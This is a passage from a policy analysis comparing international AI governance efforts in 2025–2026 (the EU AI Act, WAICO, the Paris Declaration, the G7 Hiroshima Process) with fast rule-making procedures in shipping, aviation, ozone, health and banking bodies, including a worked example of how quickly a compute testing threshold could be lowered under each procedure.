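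The Call was still useful because it brought together states that are usually in different groups. Kazakhstan, for example, signed both the Call and WAICO's founding agreement, and has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. Georgia signed both WAICO's agreement and the Council of Europe's convention. Governments outside the two AI powers do not seem to feel they have to choose one camp, at least while membership requires so little of them.

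Pax Silica also shows that the United States can assemble a middle-sized coalition when the subject suits it. Tanner and colleagues report that it began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration and had 24 signatories by the following summer. At its June 2026 summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement that favours growth in AI.

### Seven countries and a voluntary code

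The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and published principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that October. The code asks companies to assess risks before and after releasing a model, publish its capabilities and limits, protect it from theft and share information about incidents. In February 2025 the OECD opened a framework for companies to report what they have done to follow the code.

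The G7's five months is very quick by diplomatic standards. UNESCO, with 193 members, took two years to write its recommendation on AI ethics, from November 2019 to November 2021. This is one of the fairer comparisons available, because both texts are soft law, and it favours the smaller group. However, it does not isolate the effect of size. UNESCO's recommendation covers subjects including education, culture, health and the environment, while the G7 wrote for one kind of company. The G7 also wrote just after ChatGPT had made AI urgent for governments.

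The Hiroshima Process has also proved easier to start than to sustain. G7 members updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but when their leaders met in Évian, France, the following month, their joint texts did not mention it. The texts focused on children's safety online and also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Soft law such as the Hiroshima code binds no one, so governments can drop it as quickly as they adopt it, without having to repeal it or withdraw from it.

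Kerry and colleagues argued in 2025 that like-minded allies could cooperate most deeply on AI because wider groups would have less common ground, but allies don't always stay like-minded. The G7 had the same seven countries in 2026 as in 2023, but American policy had changed. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and expressly rules out any compulsory licensing. A G7 agreement on mandatory testing would have to overcome that position, just as a UN treaty would.

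### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these efforts with binding rules already in force. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 member governments, adopted it in June 2024. The law has 113 articles and 13 annexes, compared with 36 articles in the Council of Europe's convention.

AI changed a good deal during those three years and two months. The Commission wrote its proposal 19 months before ChatGPT was released, and the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for the most capable models, partly to protect their own young AI companies. Any one of them could have stopped the law if it had required unanimity, but under the EU's qualified majority rule, at least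 four governments would have had to oppose it. The three accepted a compromise, and all 27 governments endorsed the deal in February 2024.

After adoption, the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). That was more than five years after the proposal.

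The Act also has stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess borrowers. These duties were due to apply from the same day, but the EU postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027, because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives a later date, August 2028, for some high-risk systems. If the EU keeps to the new timetable, the first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

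The postponement is evidence that even a rich, well-staffed organisation with a permanent executive may be unable to put detailed AI rules into practice on time. But the amendment took only about eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, and needed no national ratifications. The EU could act that fast because it already had the power to legislate, although here it used that power to delay its rules.

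The Act's slow progress is hard to blame on the number of governments involved. The much larger World Health Organization took only three months longer to adopt the Pandemic Agreement, although it left the most difficult part for later. The EU also had to get the Act through a directly elected parliament. Still, the EU's smaller membership and majority voting did not make detailed regulation quick.

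The Act places binding duties on any developer that puts a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies. It does not bind their governments, and a company could avoid many of the duties by keeping its model out of Europe.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, seven weeks after the Call for Control, a smaller group adopted a more detailed text. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Five of them were also on the Call's original list. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

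Companies also signed the declaration, so it includes two of the leading American developers but not the American government. They promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use by staff. The shutdown promise goes further than rules that apply only once a company releases a model.

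Much of the rest depends on how the signatories interpret it. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does enough. All the signatories committed to comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This adds little for an American company at the federal level, where access before release is voluntary.

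The text is weakest on incidents. The signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyberattacks and losses of control, but they agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. After Chernobyl, governments found a duty to notify other countries the easiest rule to make binding. Eighteen willing signatories did not go that far for AI, even in a document with no legal force, which suggests that a small group can water down a text too.

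### A proposal for the G20

Britain hopes to bring the United States and China into the same agreement. On 30 November 2026, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

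The G20 has 21 members: 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It cannot make treaties, so the compact would almost certainly be soft law, and it works by consensus, so either the US or China could block it. An encouraging precedent is the set of non-binding AI principles the G20 endorsed in June 2019 with both countries present, only a month after the OECD adopted the text they were based on. The G20 could move that fast because others had already drafted the text. The principles also required no sacrifice from either country, whereas independent checks on frontier models would.

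### How far size explains the results

Small groups have moved quickly mainly on soft law. The G7 needed five months for its code of conduct, and the Paris signatories built on a statement that was only seven weeks old. Large groups can also be quick when they aren't trying to bind anyone, and their size has not stopped the United States and China from agreeing on soft law. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one that July, both without a vote, and each country supported the other's text. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a summit in England.

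Among these binding instruments, the one negotiated by the smallest group took the longest, contrary to the objection that larger bodies are slower. The Council of Europe's 57 negotiating countries drafted a convention in about two years, while the EU's 27 members took longer to agree on the AI Act. WAICO's 29 founders took less than a year. The texts that demanded more took longer. WAICO's agreement requires little beyond cooperation, the convention contains principles that governments can apply in their own way, and the AI Act regulates companies in detail. Three cases can't establish a rule, especially when their starting points are not strictly comparable. But they fit the earlier evidence that the content of an agreement affects how long it takes at least as much as the number of parties does.

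No forum of any size has bound both the United States and China to a common rule on frontier AI. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. China ratified WAICO's agreement, which the United States has not joined. Even if both treaties entered into force with both countries as full parties, neither would limit how a company trains or tests a frontier model.

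That failure is the most important result of the comparison, and it is shared by small and large groups. Agreement has been easier without one or both powers, but it then leaves out most of the world's AI computing power. Forums that include both have so far produced only non-binding texts. A faster procedure could shorten the UN's two years of preparation, but it would not by itself change what either government is willing to accept.

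The table lists the efforts from the largest group to the smallest. Times run from the first public proposal, mandate or launch to the first agreed text or meeting, unless otherwise noted.

| Effort | Members or signatories | Time taken | Legal force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 193 members; 40 experts on the panel | 21 months to the first session | None; they discuss and advise | Member; voted against the panel's appointment | Member |
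| Council of Europe AI convention | 57 countries negotiated; 21 signatories | About 2 years of drafting, after some 3 years of preparation | Binding once in force; 1 of 5 required ratifications | Signed, not ratified | Not a signatory |
| WAICO | 29 founders, later 38 | Just under 1 year to signature | Treaty creating an organisation; no known limits on AI | Not a member | Founder; first to ratify |
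| EU AI Act | 27 members | 3 years 2 months to adoption | Binding and in force; high-risk duties postponed | Not a member; its companies must comply in the EU | Not a member; its companies must comply in the EU |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20: 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Planned for 2027 | Probably soft law | G20 member | G20 member |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Published on 21 September 2026 | Soft law | Not on the initial list | Not on the initial list |
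| Paris Declaration | 9 governments and 9 companies | 7 weeks after the Call | Soft law | Government absent; Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed | Absent |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 7 countries and the EU | 5 months to the code of conduct | Soft law | Member | Not a member |

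## Can a body of over a hundred members be designed to decide quickly?

Several bodies with well over a hundred members can issue certain binding rules by a vote of the members or of a smaller organ, without a new round of ratifications each time. The procedures differ in speed and in how easily a government that loses the vote can escape the result:

| Procedure | Votes needed to adopt | Usual minimum time to effect | Way out for a dissenter |
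|---|---|---|---|
| Ship safety rules | Two thirds of parties voting | 18 months | Object, or take a one-year exemption |
| Ship pollution rules | Two thirds of parties voting | 16 months | Declare that the rule does not apply without its approval |
| Civil aviation standards | Two thirds of a 36-member council | 4 months, plus about 4 more before states apply them | Report a difference |
| Trade limits on endangered species | Two thirds of parties voting | 90 days | Enter a reservation |
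| Ozone treaty adjustments | Consensus, or two thirds with a double majority | 6 months from official notice | Leave the treaty |
| International Health Regulations | Simple majority of members voting | 12 months from official notice | Reject, or enter a reservation, within 10 months |
| Nuclear agency's Board of Governors | Simple majority of those voting, for most decisions | Immediate | None, but the Board can rarely create new duties |
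| UN Security Council | 9 of 15, with no veto | Immediate | None |

### Silence as consent in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency with 176 members, turned to tacit acceptance after formal acceptance had failed. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. Each set needed formal acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and none ever received it, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Few ministries had an urgent reason to send in the paperwork, and the number of acceptances required grew as more countries joined.

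The 1974 version of the convention reversed the burden. Article VIII, reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, sets out the steps for changing its technical rules:

1. A government proposes an amendment, and the secretariat circulates it at least six months before the meeting.
2. A committee open to every party adopts it by two thirds of those voting.
3. Governments then have a fixed period to object, normally two years and never less than one.
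4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage.
5. Otherwise it binds everyone except the objectors six months later.

If a country objects to an amendment, other countries need not recognise its ships' certificates on the matters that the amendment covers, so those ships could have trouble in foreign ports. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for a year without this penalty.

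The *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), known as MARPOL, has a similar procedure with a minimum objection period of ten months. In a typical case, governments had until 1 April 2014 to object to new rules on inspecting oil tankers. None objected, and the *Amendments To Annex I (Condition Assessment Scheme)* entered into force that October. IMO reports that amendments to its conventions now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

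### The carbon price that never reached a vote

Tacit acceptance begins only after members have adopted a rule. In October 2025, opponents of a carbon price on shipping stopped the IMO's net-zero framework before members adopted it. The framework would have limited the greenhouse gas emissions of ships' fuel and charged ships that exceeded the limits. Members had approved the draft in April by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, and it would have entered into force in 2027 if they had adopted it in October.

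The United States had stayed away from the April meeting but campaigned hard before the October one, threatening port levies, visa restrictions and tariffs (Bloomberg, 2025). Shortly before the expected vote, according to Lloyd's List, it also asked the committee to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, which MARPOL allows. The pollution rules had 108 parties at the time. Under tacit acceptance, opponents could have stopped the framework with objections from 36 parties, or from fewer if those parties had half of the world's tonnage. Explicit acceptance would have required 72 governments with at least half of the tonnage between them to formally accept it.

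Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting just before the committee could vote on the switch, according to BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by a shipowners' association. The motion passed by 57 to 49 and put the decision off for a year, as Waterways Journal's *IMO delays net zero framework vote* (2025) reported. Adjournment needed only a simple majority, while adoption needed two thirds. If the same 106 delegations had split the same way on adoption, the framework would have fallen 22 votes short, although some of those who voted for delay might have supported it.

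The extra year did not produce an agreement. In 2026 the United States again called for explicit acceptance, arguing that the issue was too large for the tacit procedure, according to Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap net zero framework after formal submission*. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reported in September that the text had survived largely intact. But when the committee met again from 30 November to 4 December, members approved an outline for a replacement instead of voting on the framework.

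The outline is weaker and leaves more open. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces two sets of emissions targets with a single set that would split later, but specifies neither the date of the split nor the new targets. The outline would also let shipping companies meet their obligations by investing in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit. Members will negotiate over the new text in April 2027, and The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions* reports that the adjourned session could resume on 15 October 2027. If members adopt the rules that day, the rules could take effect in February 2029 at the earliest. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, also reports that the rules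 would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned.

According to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), most countries backed the framework's core design, but a handful prevented progress. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. According to Gao, he argued that forcing a result at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification. The IMO may decide by a two-thirds majority, but it behaved much like a body that needs consensus because members expected to depend on the losing side afterwards.

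The same committee could still use its fast procedure for other proposals. In spring 2026 it adopted the world's largest emission control area, a zone of stricter air pollution limits in the north-east Atlantic, as The Maritime Executive reported in *IMO Adopts World’s Largest Emission Control Area and Other Issues at MPEC*. The zone had been in the same package as the net-zero framework in October 2025, but BIMCO considered it uncontroversial. The same members considered both proposals under the same procedure, so the outcomes differed because of what each proposal would cost and who opposed it.

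American ships make up only about one per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, so the United States alone could not have used the tonnage clause to block the framework. Its influence came from the pressure it could apply outside the IMO to other governments, and no voting rule protects members against that.

### A council for aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 members, but a council of 36 adopts its standards. The members elect the council every three years, and the founding treaty requires them to give adequate representation to the states of chief importance in air transport. Twenty-four votes are enough to adopt a standard. A majority of all members can then reject it, but the *ICAO Amendment Process* notes that this has never happened. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices.

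Governments tolerate so much delegation partly because opting out of a standard is easy. A state that finds it impracticable to comply doesn't need permission, but it must notify the organisation of the difference, within 60 days for an amendment. The obligation is therefore weaker than an ordinary treaty duty. But an aircraft whose certificate records that it falls short of an international standard may fly abroad only with the consent of the countries it enters, so an airline that wants foreign routes has good reason to comply even if its government would rather not.

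ICAO's council can act very quickly. On 22 February 2016 it banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, with effect from 1 April, because of the risk of fire. But ICAO estimates that a standard usually takes about two years from proposal to adoption. Most of that time goes on technical study and consultation, so delegating the vote to 36 states saves very little of it. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, the council took 20 months to adopt a standard on tracking aircraft every fifteen minutes, and gave airlines three more years to comply.

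### Adjustments that bind everyone

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has 198 parties, which can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers through decisions called adjustments. Article 2 requires six months' notice of a proposal and every effort to reach consensus, with a two-thirds vote as a last resort. An adjustment binds all parties, including any that voted against it. A party cannot opt out of one without withdrawing from the whole protocol, which none has ever done.

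Originally, the two thirds also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which favoured rich countries. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this requirement with two separate majorities. More than half of the developing countries voting and more than half of the other parties voting must now agree, so neither group can impose an adjustment on the other.

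This process produced demanding rules quickly. The 1987 text required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the late 1990s. The first *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) required a complete phase-out by 2000 instead. The parties agreed on them on 29 June 1990, and they took effect about eight months later, on 7 March 1991. In November 1992 the parties brought the date forward to 1996, again binding every party, as the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records. A later set of adjustments also took eight months to take effect, from December 1995 to August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

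The parties have made every adjustment by consensus, without a vote. The possibility of a vote may have discouraged holdouts, as it probably did in the high seas talks, but it also helped that governments had already agreed to reduce these chemicals, manufacturers were developing substitutes, and a fund paid many of poorer countries' costs.

Adjustments also apply only to chemicals the treaty already controls. To add a new group, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. They added the refrigerants known as HFCs this way in October 2016. The amendment entered into force in January 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until October 2022. If an AI treaty separated adjustments from amendments in the same way, its members could lower an existing testing threshold within months, but a new duty, such as protecting models from theft, might take years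 to bind every important country.

### The opt-outs from the health regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO) can issue regulations by a simple majority of its members on a short list of subjects, including quarantine and the control of disease across borders. The regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time. After Covid-19, governments used this route to revise the International Health Regulations while they negotiated the separate Pandemic Agreement.

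The two efforts are a useful comparison because they involved almost the same countries at the same time. A working group began considering about 300 proposed changes to the regulations in November 2022. The WHO's assembly adopted the revisions by consensus on 1 June 2024, and they entered into force on 19 September 2025. The revisions created a new level of international alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. The Pandemic Agreement still isn't open for signature, but it contains harder promises, so the procedure explains only part of the difference in speed.

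Some governments used their right to opt out. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, calling them a threat to its sovereignty, and Italy rejected them the same month. The earlier version of the regulations still applied to both countries. Opting out can also leave members on different timetables. A few states, including Iran and Slovakia, had eight more months than other members to decide on the 2024 changes because they had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the waiting period.

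The health regulations can still work fairly well if one of nearly two hundred countries does not use the new alert system, but an AI testing rule would lose most of its value if the country with the leading developers opted out.

### Putting the numbers in an annex

Most of these treaties keep their technical detail in annexes that members can update. A framework convention goes further by starting with general duties and leaving most of the specific ones to later protocols or annexes.

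CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, shows how fast an annex can change. Its 185 parties list protected species in appendices, which they can amend by a two-thirds vote. A change becomes binding after 90 days, and a party that disagrees can enter a reservation within that time. In October 1989 the parties banned international trade in ivory, and the ban took effect in January 1990. Several southern African countries entered reservations, and Britain entered a six-month reservation on behalf of Hong Kong, a major ivory market.

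But the 90 days do not include the wait for a meeting. CITES parties usually meet every two or three years, so a new problem waits more than a year, on average, for a vote at an ordinary meeting. To benefit from a short legal delay, an AI body would need to meet several times a year or let members vote between meetings.

A framework treaty can also leave binding limits for later. The UN climate convention of 1992 set no binding limits on any country's emissions. The first came in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which took until 2005 to enter into force and never bound the United States. The ozone treaty worked better because its 1987 Montreal Protocol set initial limits and let members tighten them without ratification.

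### What a small organ can decide

The International Atomic Energy Agency delegates many decisions to its 35-member Board of Governors. The Board normally meets five times a year and decides most questions by simple majority. It began work on the nuclear accident conventions within a month of Chernobyl. It can also find that a country has broken its inspection agreement and report that country to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in February 2006 by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

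The Board's power to apply existing rules is much stronger than its power to write new ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from the agency. In 1997 the Board approved a model agreement with wider inspection rights, but each country had to accept it separately. Iran signed its version in 2003 and never ratified it. A council for AI could likewise judge whether a developer's tests met an agreed standard, but it could not give its inspectors access to new sites unless the founding treaty already allowed it.

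The UN Security Council has far broader powers when it finds a threat to peace. It used them in Resolution 1373, its 2001 order on terrorist financing, and again in Resolution 1540 in April 2004. Resolution 1540 required every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials. Negotiations took several months, but the duties applied immediately and no state could opt out.

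Governments acted more slowly. Two years after the Council adopted Resolution 1540, 62 countries had not submitted a first report on how they were carrying it out. Some governments lacked staff or relevant laws, and others resented a small body legislating for them.

Of these organs, only the Security Council could bind every state on AI today without a new treaty. It would have to find that some use or development of AI threatened international peace, and China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States could each veto the decision. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 passed unanimously partly because they targeted terrorists and did not restrict the permanent members' own weapons. The Council might similarly order all states to stop criminal groups from acquiring stolen frontier models. A rule requiring American and Chinese companies to accept foreign inspection would be much more likely to be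 vetoed.

### Lowering a threshold three ways

Suppose that an AI body with 150 members requires developers to test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Better algorithms are making smaller training runs more dangerous, so the staff propose lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵. The change could take this many months:

| Stage | New treaty | Tacit acceptance | Council vote |
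|---|---|---|---|
| Technical study | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mandate, notice or consultation | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Negotiation | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait between adoption and effect | 31 | 16 | 4 |
| **Total** | **55** | **28** | **13** |

The figures for a new treaty assume that members need only a year to negotiate one number, and then wait as long as the parties to the high seas treaty did. The tacit acceptance column uses MARPOL's minimum periods and assumes that members meet as soon as the notice period ends. The council consults members for three months, votes at once, and then applies the four-month delay used in aviation. All three cases assume that nobody blocks the change or opts out, and that companies and national regulators prepare during the final wait.

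The delays matter because algorithms continue to improve. If their gains triple the effective compute of a given training run every year, then after m months:

growth in effective compute = 3^(m/12)

This comes to about 154 times after 55 months, 13 times after 28 months and 3.3 times after 13 months. The new threshold is ten times lower, so each figure must be divided by ten. On the day the change took effect, the largest model a developer could train without testing would have 15 times as much effective compute as when the study began under a new treaty, 1.3 times as much under tacit acceptance and a third as much after a council vote, so only the council vote would have made the rule stricter in practice.

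A tenfold cut offsets about 25 months of progress at this rate. If gains only doubled each year, it would offset 40 months, and tacit acceptance would be fast enough. Preparation time matters just as much. A council that copied aviation's usual pace would take two years from proposal to adoption and another eight months until states apply the standard. The total of 32 months is longer than in the tacit acceptance example.

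Members could avoid repeated votes by agreeing on a schedule in advance, as the ozone treaty's parties did with their phase-out dates. For example, the threshold might fall by two thirds each year unless a qualified majority stopped it. But a fixed schedule can rest on a wrong forecast. If the drafters expected gains to triple each year and gains only doubled, the threshold would be about five times too low after four years, and developers would have to test many models that nobody had meant to cover. A council that could correct the schedule, or issue a temporary order in an emergency, would reduce that risk.

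### The wait for the first rule

The example starts with a body that already exists and already has a testing rule. Several of the treaties behind today's fast procedures took years to enter into force:

| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation convention | December 1944 | April 1947 | 2 years 4 months |
| Convention creating the IMO | March 1948 | March 1958 | 10 years |
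| MARPOL | November 1973 | October 1983, in a revised form | 9 years 11 months |
| Ship safety convention | November 1974 | May 1980 | 5 years 6 months |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | 1 year 3 months |

The Montreal Protocol took effect quickly partly because it needed only eleven ratifications, provided that those parties accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold based on share of the world's computing power, which would let it start early without leaving out the countries that matter most. However, the United States has so much of that computing power that a two-thirds requirement would let it block the treaty by refusing to ratify it.

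The same problem arises with every later decision. If an AI body copied the IMO's tonnage clause and let members with half of the world's AI computing power block a change, the United States could block every change alone. Without such a clause, the United States could be outvoted, but it might opt out. Another option is to require separate majorities of AI-developing states and of all other states. The effect would depend on which states counted as AI-developing. If only the United States and China did, a majority of that group would require both. If ten countries with significant AI companies did, six of them could outvote the United States, which might then refuse to join.

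Fast procedures also work best where members share an aim and leave technical questions for later. Lowering a compute threshold is more than a technical change, because it determines which companies must delay a release and open their models to inspectors. If governments see that as a contest over economic or military power, they will probably fight over the number as hard as they fought over the carbon price. A faster way to adjust the rule would not help much until negotiators had settled the main question of whether frontier developers must accept outside testing at all.

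### Proposals for an AI body

Some recent proposals separate the lasting parts of an AI agreement from those that need frequent changes. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) recommends a single framework instrument with six annexes. One would contain a common system for evaluating frontier models, with risk categories and disclosure thresholds. Others would cover subjects such as access to computing power, which could win developing countries' support for the safety annex.

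The annexes would vary in legal weight, since one is a declaration and another a set of guidelines. Camelli and de Mooij designed the plan for the UN Dialogue, so governments would need a separate mandate to turn any of it into a treaty. To keep a binding evaluation annex up to date, that treaty would need an amendment procedure such as tacit acceptance, and meetings frequent enough to use it. Negotiators would also do well to let governments adopt the evaluation annex on its own, so that a dispute over election content or data access could not delay it.

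*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes delegating more of the details. Its Global AI Treaty Organisation would begin with one narrow aim, preventing a global catastrophe caused by AI, and leave human rights and other divisive values out of the initial agreement. Members would accept broad safety requirements, while independent working groups would write the technical standards and update them as AI changes. Governments would keep a veto over the basic ethical standards.

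This division resembles those that have worked in aviation and ozone protection, with political agreement on the aim and faster decisions on the means. But the boundary between aim and means would be hard to enforce. A government that disliked a new testing standard could call it a basic ethical question and claim its veto. The founding treaty would have to specify who decides which questions are technical, and by what majority.

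Bayer also suggests a way to penalise non-compliance. The organisation would keep a central register of the programming interfaces, or APIs, that connect advanced AI systems to other software, and providers that broke its standards could lose their access keys. This would put pressure on a company even if its government had stayed out, roughly as doubts about a ship's certificates do in foreign ports. But ships have to enter ports, whereas Bayer acknowledges that no physical limit stops a company from creating new interfaces. The system would depend on states, cloud providers and major customers refusing to deal with unregistered services.

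## How can a small group write rules that outsiders follow?

The fast procedures in large bodies all depend on a founding treaty. A club, a small group of states that makes rules among its members, doesn't need a treaty if its standards aren't legally binding. Outsiders sometimes follow these standards anyway. For example, more than a hundred countries adopted the first international rule on bank capital, although only twelve helped write it.

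A voluntary standard can come to bind in practice in several ways:

- Members write it into their national laws, and other countries copy those laws.
- Members examine one another's laws and publish the results, a process called peer review.
- Members admit foreign companies to their markets only if those companies, or the regulators who supervise them, meet the standard.
- Members penalise countries that stay outside, for example with tariffs or public warnings.

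Financial regulators have used most of these methods for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

### The Basel Committee and bank capital

In June 1974, the German bank Herstatt failed during a trading day, leaving foreign banks unpaid for currency they had already delivered. By the end of that year, the central banks of the Group of Ten, an association of rich countries, had set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its members are central banks and banking regulators rather than foreign ministries. It works by consensus, and its decisions have no legal force.

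The committee's best-known rules concern capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Its 1988 accord, now called Basel I, set a minimum ratio:

capital / risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

The weights depended on the borrower. A loan to an ordinary company counted in full, a home mortgage counted at half its value, and a loan to the government of an OECD country usually didn't count at all. A bank with $100 million of loans therefore needed $8 million of capital if it had lent to companies and $4 million if it had lent to home buyers.

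The committee has since rewritten the rule several times:

| Accord | Members when finished | Drafting | Time | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 12 | January 1987 to July 1988 | 1 year 6 months | End of 1992 |
| Basel II | 13 | June 1999 to June 2004 | 5 years | End of 2006 |
| Basel III | 27 | September 2008 to December 2010 | 2 years 3 months | 2013, in stages to 2019 |
| Final part of Basel III | 28 | December 2014 to December 2017 | 3 years | January 2022, later 2023 |

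These times run from the first public proposal or, for Basel III, from the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, so they leave out earlier discussions. They average about three years, compared with just over five for the universal treaties on the sea, climate, cybercrime and pandemics. Three years is still too long for setting a technical threshold on AI.

The Basel Committee doubled in size in 2009, when countries such as China, India and Brazil joined, and then finished Basel III in less than half the time Basel II had taken. Regulators had spent much of the Basel II negotiations arguing over how far large banks could use their own models to calculate risk, but the 2008 financial crisis made them willing to agree.

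Even among the Basel Committee's own members, agreement on Basel I depended partly on a threat of exclusion. Talks on capital had made little progress for years until January 1987, when American and British regulators announced a joint standard. Foreign banks might have to meet it to operate in New York or London. Japan, whose banks were large and held little capital, accepted a common rule within the year. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the United States used its market power to shift costs onto foreign banks, especially Japanese ones.

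Countries outside the committee had other reasons to copy its rules. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, a 2020 collection edited by Emily Jones, found that regulators in poorer countries often adopted Basel standards to reassure foreign investors or to help their banks expand abroad. Some did so even though the rules were too complex for their banking systems. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also assess countries against the committee's principles for supervising banks.

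Governments can adopt rules without properly enforcing them. In *Governing Finance*, Walter (2008) describes "mock compliance" in East Asian countries after the financial crisis of 1997–98, where governments passed the recommended laws but enforced them loosely. Committee members have also fallen short. In 2014 the committee's own reviewers judged the EU's version of Basel III "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the EU faced no penalty. The United States missed the 2023 start date for the final part of Basel III. A committee without legal powers can embarrass a large member but can't force it to comply.

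### The Financial Stability Board

The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009 to watch for dangers that no single regulator could see. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU, along with bodies such as the IMF and the Basel Committee. About 70 other jurisdictions take part through regional groups. The FSB also works by consensus and cannot create legal duties.

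The Financial Stability Board (FSB) mostly coordinates. After the 2008 crisis, G20 leaders asked it to deal with banks so large that governments felt forced to rescue them. In November 2011 the FSB published a list of 29 such banks, and the Basel Committee wrote a rule requiring them to hold extra capital, initially between 1 and 2.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. National regulators then imposed the requirement. The FSB did not have to inspect the banks itself because its members could already do so at home.

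In 2021 the FSB concluded that these reforms had made large banks more resilient and that the benefits outweighed the costs, though it was judging its own programme. But a government under pressure may still choose its own solution. When Credit Suisse, a bank on the list, nearly collapsed in 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it down along the lines the FSB recommended. They instead used emergency powers to arrange a takeover by its rival UBS.

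The FSB wrote recommendations for cryptocurrencies, a fast-moving technology, faster than many national regulators put them into practice. It proposed the recommendations in October 2022 and finished them nine months later. When it reviewed its members' progress in October 2025, more than two years after that, it still found significant gaps and inconsistencies in their rules.

The Financial Stability Board already treats AI as a financial risk. In April 2026 it was collecting information from members about Mythos, an Anthropic model that regulators feared could help carry out autonomous cyberattacks (Claims Journal, 2026). In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

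The board is also writing guidance on how banks should use AI. It published a draft in June 2026, and Bowman (2026) said in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* that the Federal Reserve wanted to finish it that year as part of the American G20 presidency. The United States has been helping to write an international text on AI while rejecting international governance of AI in general. The guidance covers banks, which regulators already supervise, and places no duties on the companies that build frontier models.

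### The grey list

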